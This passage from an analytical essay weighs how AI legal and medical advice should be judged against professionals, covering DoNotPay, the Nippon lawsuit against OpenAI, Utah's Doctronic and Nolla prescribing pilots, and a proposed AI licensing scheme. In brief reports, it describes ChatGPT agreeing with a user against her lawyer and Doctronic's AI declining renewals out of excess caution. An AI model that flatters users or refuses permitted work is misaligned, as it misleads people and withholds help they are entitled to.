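An average can also hide a group of clients for whom the AI is worse than a professional. Suppose professionals succeed 75 percent of the time with all clients, while an AI succeeds 83 percent of the time with nine-tenths of clients and 53 percent of the time with the rest. The AI averages 80 percent, so regulators who looked at the average would approve it, even though one client in ten would have a 22-point lower chance of success than with a professional. A similar gap is plausible in law, since the models in Vals AI's research test did much worse on family law than on health law.

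Professionals don't serve everyone equally either, as the Philadelphia murder defendants' experience shows, so it is fairest to compare AI with professionals separately for each group. AI may well do better than professionals for some people who are now badly served. Early commenters on one of Utah's pilots praised its help in several languages and at any hour, according to the project's status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office plans to collect data on particular groups of patients later.

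The worked example also assumes that clients know what their claims are worth. Someone who thinks her $50,000 claim is worth $5,000 would choose the AI and lose $5,020 on average by not hiring the lawyer. A good system would catch her mistake and refer her to a lawyer. But the supplier's income may influence how readily it refers people. Doctronic, for example, offers free conversations with an AI and charges $39 for a video visit with a physician, so it has a financial reason to refer too many people. A company that sold only the AI would have a reason to refer too few. Clients can't easily detect either bias, because referral is a credence good too.

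Finally, a client can sue a negligent professional such as a lawyer, who usually has insurance. Suppose a lawyer and an AI each make a blunder in 2 percent of cases that loses the client $20,000, and the lawyer's insurer repays half while the AI company repays at most $200. The right to sue is then worth an average of $200 against the lawyer and at most $4 against the AI company. That difference is small compared with the $2,480 difference in price. Liability probably does more good by giving suppliers a reason to prevent blunders than by compensating clients, although it can also make advice too defensive, as may have happened with the hospital chatbot in Sichuan.

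Confidentiality could matter more. According to Bayles, a federal judge in New York ruled in February 2026 that a man accused of securities fraud could not keep his conversations with the chatbot Claude out of the case, because Claude was not his lawyer. Two other judges have protected material that people representing themselves produced with AI for their cases. Until courts settle the question, the other side may be able to use what a client tells a chatbot as evidence.

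### Nurses and paralegals with AI

In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), the economist David Autor suggests an alternative to choosing between a professional and a machine. He argues that AI could let people with some training, but less than an elite professional has, do work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other experts. He thinks this would lower prices and improve the jobs of workers without college degrees. He presents it as something society could achieve, not as a forecast.

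Autor's model is the American nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only physicians could once do. The number of nurse practitioners nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Better electronic records helped them make good decisions, but Autor gives most of the credit to institutions. Nurses and doctors had to create training programs and a certification system, and then win changes in the law against opposition from the American Medical Association.

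Autor's evidence that AI could repeat this comes from less demanding work. In an experiment on professional writing tasks, ChatGPT cut the time people took by 40 percent, and the weakest writers who used it did about as well as the median writer without it. In a study of customer service, new agents with AI took three months to reach the level that others reached in ten. But in an experiment with radiologists, AI did not improve diagnoses, although it was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of the radiologists. They tended to overrule its confident predictions and follow its uncertain ones. Autor recommends more training to fix this.

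He is much less hopeful about people with no training. He compares them to a homeowner who replaces a fuse box by following a YouTube video and finds that the wiring in the wall doesn't match. The video is useful to an electrician, who knows what to do next, but dangerous to the homeowner. The argument is good for inserting a catheter, one of his own examples, but weaker for written advice, where the client can describe the mismatch and the AI can respond.

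The worked example can include a legal version of his proposal. Suppose a paralegal, who has some legal training but no license to practice law, uses AI and wins 65 percent of claims for a fee of $400. For claims between $3,800 and $42,000, the paralegal is a better choice than either the AI alone or the lawyer. Many clients would have claims in that range.

Whether such a range exists depends on what the paralegal or nurse adds. Autor wrote in early 2024 that AI was not trustworthy with facts and numbers, which left an obvious job for a person. By 2025 even physicians no longer improved AI's written answers to health questions, and nurses would probably not do better. A nurse can still examine the patient, take blood and notice confusion. The Kenyan trial, which found no clear effect on treatment failure, gave AI to workers of this kind but compared them only with colleagues who worked without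 it. Testing Autor's proposal would require comparing workers who have AI with doctors, or with no care where there are no doctors.

### DoNotPay's advertising

American authorities have applied the benchmark of the average professional most directly in a case about advertising. DoNotPay, a subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's and had employed no lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

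In February 2025, the Commission issued its final order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may no longer advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence for the claim.

DoNotPay set its own benchmark by promising a lawyer's work. The order does not require legal AI to be as good as a lawyer, so a company that promises only to be better than a web search would need evidence for that instead. In the worked example, a company whose AI wins 55 percent of claims could honestly advertise that it nearly doubles the chance of winning for someone who would otherwise handle the claim alone.

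This approach suits a credence good because it makes the seller, who can afford it, measure quality. Its gap is that a company that makes no claims about quality needs no evidence. Companies that want to claim that their products equal lawyers now have some evidence for narrow tasks, such as the research questions on which four AI products beat one firm's lawyers, but that evidence would not support a claim to win as many cases.

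### Who may give legal advice

American state laws against unauthorized practice forbid people without a law license from applying legal knowledge to someone's particular circumstances, and in some states breaking these laws is a felony. A person can meet the minimum standard for a license by passing the exam and satisfying the other requirements, but an AI has no way to qualify. These laws can therefore prohibit a perfect answer from an unlicensed source while allowing a poor one from a lawyer.

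The rules are meant to protect clients who can't judge quality for themselves. Engstrom agrees with that aim but warns that licensing can also come to protect lawyers' earnings. The small English study of wills, which found no clear advantage for solicitors, gives his warning some support.

The legal disputes over LegalZoom, a company whose software fills in legal documents from customers' answers, were more about who had prepared the documents than whether the documents were any good. Customers in Missouri sued it in 2011 for practicing law without a license. The judge let the case go ahead, reasoning that using a computer program instead of pen and paper did "not change the essence of the transaction". According to Curl and colleagues, LegalZoom then compensated the customers and changed its business, and it faced further actions in North Carolina, California and New Jersey between 2015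 and 2024.

The nonprofit Upsolve tried to replace the licensing minimum with a standard closer to the help people would otherwise get. It wanted to train volunteers to help New Yorkers fill in the form for answering debt collection lawsuits, which most defendants never answer. Because this could count as practicing law, Upsolve asked a federal court to declare that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the advice. The judge agreed and issued an injunction. New York appealed, and the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw the injunction out because the judge had applied the wrong constitutional test.

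Upsolve's practical case was strong, because a volunteer with modest training only has to do better than no advice at all. But its legal argument was about speech, and a court can decide whether the state may restrict speech without deciding whether clients would be better off. It is also unclear whether the rules apply to AI. Curl and colleagues report that some scholars think they don't cover chatbots, either because software is not a person or because it merely provides information, while the New York bar has warned that chatbots "hover on the line".

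A lawsuit by the insurer Nippon Life against OpenAI may clarify this. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon in 2024 and later wondered whether she had accepted too little. According to Nippon's complaint, her lawyer told her that she could not reopen the case. She asked ChatGPT whether the lawyer was gaslighting her, and its answer confirmed her suspicions. She then made about four dozen filings in just over a year, including one that cited a real case with the wrong court, year and subject.

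In March 2026 Nippon sued OpenAI for interfering with the settlement and practicing law without a license. Bayles puts the claim at $10 million. OpenAI says the complaint has no merit. The case was still at an early stage in May. Since October 2025, OpenAI's terms have forbidden people to use ChatGPT for legal advice. One lawyer Bayles interviewed expects this rule to protect the company from later claims, but it doesn't improve the answers people will still get.

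The unlicensed-practice claim uses the licensing minimum as its standard. According to Nippon, ChatGPT also failed the outside-option test, because Dela Torre already had a lawyer and the chatbot persuaded her not to believe him. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation says legal aid lawyers spend all day telling people what they can't do. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users is badly suited to that part of the job, and tests made up of research questions don't measure that skill.

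The complaint also comes from the client's opponent, not the client. The insurer and the court bear the cost of answering four dozen filings, and none of the four marks includes it. That cost is a reason for some restriction. But if courts stopped chatbots from giving any legal advice, the client in the worked example with a $5,000 claim would have to act alone and lose $1,230 on average.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

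Utah has gone furthest in letting AI do a doctor's work. A 2024 state law created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to suspend particular rules for a company while it tests a product. Doctronic's AI has been renewing prescriptions under one of these agreements since January 2026. It can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, but not for controlled substances or injections.

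The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the AI checks the prescription against a national database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If the answers fit the guidelines, it approves the renewal. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose.

Nolla Health got permission to go further, with an AI that issues first prescriptions for acne to adults in Utah. It chooses among preapproved creams and other topical treatments based on photographs and structured questions, and does not treat severe acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) puts the starting price at $4.99 a month. Both pilots reduce physician review in stages. In the table, Doctronic's stages come from the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence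 Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) and Nolla's from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

| | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each prescription before it goes out | first 250 patients | first 100 patients |
| A physician reviews every decision afterwards | next 1,000 patients | second stage, covering 500 patients |
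| A physician reviews a sample | 5 to 10% each month | weekly |

These numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If none of 500 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. The last stage is even less likely to reveal rare mistakes. If Doctronic makes a dangerous decision once in 1,000 renewals and handles 1,000 a month, a reviewer who checks 10 percent of the renewals has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing a dangerous decision in any given month.

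The first results come from Doctronic's early months, when physicians were still checking everything. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of these recommendations and asked for more information about the rest. After a second physician reviewed those, at least one of the two had found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. When the AI declined and passed a clinical case to a physician, reviewers agreed in 69 percent of cases and found the AI overly cautious in the other 31 percent.

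Most of the disagreement was therefore about caution, which is reassuring. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They also judged each case on information the AI had gathered, so they might not have known if it had failed to ask about a relevant symptom. The state has started an independent review. After about three months, the state's office knew of no serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found that people who tried to trick the system might succeed.

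Nolla's pilot runs until October 5, 2027. The main figure so far comes from the company itself, which says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in earlier real cases.

Agreement with physicians is a version of the average-professional benchmark, but it can show at most that the AI is about as good as they are, because a case where the AI is right and the physician is wrong counts against the AI. Doctronic's agreement promises "clinical equivalency" with ordinary care and lists agreement with physicians as one measure, but doesn't say what percentage would be enough. The measures also omit how often two physicians would agree on the same renewals, a comparison needed to interpret the 91 percent figure.

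Utah's officials decided how strict to be mostly by considering the care people actually get. Critics wanted Doctronic to see each patient's full medical record. In its May memorandum, the office replied that this would hold AI to a standard that several ordinary ways of getting a prescription refilled don't meet. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, doctors covering for colleagues approve queues of requests with little review of each one, and pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills from dispensing records alone. The office decided that Doctronic should encourage patients to share their records but should not refuse those who declined.

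The office also gave reasons to doubt the comparison. A pharmacist sees the customer and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, while Doctronic does neither. Most of these renewals are for chronic disease, where past test results matter most. The office therefore proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and requiring regular physician visits for patients on some blood thinners. It also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms stating that Doctronic could not be liable for malpractice.

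The memorandum addresses the outside option, meaning what patients would do without the AI, by discussing those who stop taking their medicine. Published estimates link this problem to about 125,000 American deaths a year. How much of it the pilot can prevent depends on who uses the AI. Suppose 1,000 people do, the AI wrongly renews 30 prescriptions, and 1 percent of those errors lead to a hospital admission. The AI then causes 0.3 admissions on average. If 100 of the 1,000 would otherwise have run out of medicine, and 2 percent of them would have ended up in hospital, the AI prevents 2 admissions and does far more good than harm. If only 10 would have run out, it prevents 0.2 admissions and does slightly more harm than good, unless doctors would have made some of the same errors. None of the agreed measures records what users would have done without the AI, so the pilot's results can't be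 used to distinguish these cases.

Doctors objected to the process as well as the standard. Members of the state's medical licensing board learned about the pilot from the news, and 11 of them asked the state to stop it (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). None of the five AI specialists who oversaw the program was a doctor. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

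It is also unclear who would be responsible if a patient were injured. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but the state won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility. Federal law is another problem, because a state can suspend only its own rules. But the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

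### A license for AI doctors

Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, objects in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that under Utah's approach companies choose their own benchmarks, persuade officials to accept them and study performance afterwards. He and two colleagues had earlier proposed that AI should need a license, much as a doctor does. In April 2026 Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a detailed scheme in *JAMA* for how the government should test AI. Wachter and Emanuel both support it, although they disagree about whether doctors will keep improving AI's work.

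Bergman explained the scheme to Penn LDI, a health policy institute, with the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. An AI model would first take all three parts of the national medical licensing exam, plus any relevant specialist exams, and would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates. It would then see patients in the clinic while clinicians reviewed its cases, as they do for doctors in training. If it did well enough, it would get a license for certain tasks in that setting. The license might let it take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe alone. The license would last one or two years, with continued monitoring. Developers' fees would fund a new federal office to run the system.

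The scheme uses three of the benchmarks. The outside option is the reason for the scheme, since the clinic's patients now wait weeks or drive for hours. The exam requires AI to score roughly as well as the average professional. That is harder than what people face, because a human candidate only has to pass, and by definition half of human candidates score below the median. The supervised period is closer to the licensing minimum, because it requires adequate performance.

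The exam is unlikely to exclude many models. AI has already achieved a perfect score on MedQA's licensing questions, and Bressman says that passing such an exam is "no longer a meaningful benchmark" for AI. A model can score very well on one and still invent facts, agree too readily with patients or give different answers to the same question. Screening therefore depends almost entirely on the supervised period and on what counts as adequate performance.

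That period would improve on the tests with prepared cases, because the AI would have to question actual patients. But one clinic has too few patients to test for rare, serious harms. By the earlier non-inferiority calculation, ruling out a one-fifth increase in a serious harm that affects 1 percent of patients takes nearly 39,000 cases in each group. A clinic with 5,000 visits a year would need almost eight years. Clinics could pool their results, although Bergman also wants each health system to check the AI on its own patients, since an AI that works well in one place may fail in another.

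Developers also replace their models every few months. If each new version had to repeat the supervised trial, patients would usually be using a model that was already out of date. Letting the license carry over would give them the newer model sooner, but nobody would have supervised that version with patients. A regulator could require a shorter trial for small changes and a full one for large changes. It would need some way to tell them apart, though, and developers can't always predict how an update will change a model's behavior.
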